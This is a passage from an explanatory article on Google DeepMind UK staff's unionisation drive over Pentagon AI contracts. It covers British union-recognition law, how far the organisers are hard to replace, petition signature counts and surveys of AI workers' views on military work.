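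Management had already taken this position in May, when a spokesperson quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) described the request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday". British law largely supports it, because a union that wins recognition through the legal process gains a right to bargain over only those three subjects and needs the employer's agreement to add others. Even if the staff won the ballot, they would have no legal right to bargain over Pentagon work.

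The organisers would have to rely on being hard to replace. Employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers since 2018. Steinhorn's sources were more hopeful, since DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has had no layoffs in years. Both can be true, because a laboratory may fear losing its best scientists while the rest of the company grows less dependent on any one engineer. The organisers also want to act before AI can do their jobs, after which a strike would do Google much less damage.

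### How many employees agree?

About 4,000 people signed the Maven letter, nearly 5 per cent of the roughly 85,000 employees that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had at the time. The 600 who signed in April 2026 were about 0.3 per cent of roughly 190,000. This comparison probably exaggerates the fall in support, because by 2026 employees had seen Google fire people over Nimbus. In *GBye From Zora*, a farewell letter to colleagues, an organiser whom Google fired mentions having enough savings not to need work immediately. An employee with a mortgage or a work visa might fully agree with a petition but still not sign it.

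Older surveys suggest that most AI workers did not oppose all military work. Aiken, Kagan and Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI professionals in the United States for a 2020 report. Only about a quarter felt negative about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and respondents were more willing to do humanitarian than battlefield work. Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They found overwhelming opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons, but much less opposition to other military uses, particularly logistics.

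In interviews with AI firms from October 2025, no interviewee called ethics a deal breaker. This is useful evidence about how firms approach the military as a customer, but weaker evidence about their engineers. The interviews also took place before the Pentagon demanded that every supplier allow "any lawful use".

The surveys are now out of date, and the contracts have removed the distinction that mattered most to respondents. In 2019, a researcher could support software for moving supplies and oppose software for choosing targets. Under contracts that allow "any lawful use", the army can use the same model for both, and nobody has published a good survey of how AI workers feel about selling a model for both uses.

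Opinion also seems to differ between offices. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worried more about existential risk than about military contracts, while Gaza had driven much of the organising in London. Only union members took part in the 98 per cent vote, so it is weak evidence of opinion in the wider office. The coming ballot will include everyone eligible, but some of them will be voting on the basis of hours and holidays rather than military contracts.
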